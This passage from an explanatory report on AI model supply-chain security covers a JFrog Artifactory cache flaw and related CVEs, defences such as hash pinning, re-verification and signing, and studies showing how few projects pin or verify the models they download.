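JFrog published the flaw on August 12 with a severity of 5.3 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026). The score is moderate partly because the attack works only under particular conditions, so it may understate the danger from agents that can easily retry. CISA lists the flaw as known to have been exploited, according to stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). Also on August 12, JFrog disclosed two other flaws that could put untrusted content in the cache. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69106* (2026) scores one at 8.8, and its *CVE-2026-69105* (2026) scores the other at 8.1.

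A machine can protect itself from a bad cache by requesting an image by its hash instead of its name, then recomputing the hash before running it. The machine would reject a substitute because the hash wouldn't match. A company that verifies files only when they enter storage will miss a later substitution, so CoSAI recommends checking again immediately before loading a model.

### How many people use these checks

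Few projects pin their models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 fairly popular GitHub applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. That count includes applications that specified a tag, so the share that pinned an exact version was probably lower.

Hash checks seem to be rarer still. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for recurring patterns in code that used models a scanner had flagged as unsafe. None of the patterns included a hash check or any other verification of where the model came from. But developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most, and a search for common patterns would miss the occasional project with its own check. Hugging Face's `datasets` library also skips checksums (hashes for detecting changed files) by default to make downloads faster.

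Evidence on signing is more limited. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool that checks downloaded models for signatures, calls model signing "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Hugging Face has long supported an older method, in which users sign individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the hub did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the hub's own display of which signatures were valid. They could not trust that display if an intruder controlled the hub.

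Signing is uncommon for ordinary code too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion public code changes. Most of the signatures came from developers who were already security-conscious or well known. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone checks them.

Pinning probably takes less work than developers fear. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases of 323 projects and found that the set of models changed in 406 of 2,814 cases, about one in seven. Software libraries changed three times as often. The study counted models that developers added, removed or swapped, so it doesn't show how often publishers update a model under the same name. But developers who already review their models when making these changes could update the pinned versions at the same time.

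Hugging Face's download library could automate most of pinning by saving the version identifier and hashes the first time a project fetches a model, then requiring confirmation before it accepts anything different. Package managers for ordinary software already do something similar with a lockfile, a list of the exact versions a project uses. Staff at the company in the example would then have to approve an unexpected new version, which would otherwise be installed automatically.
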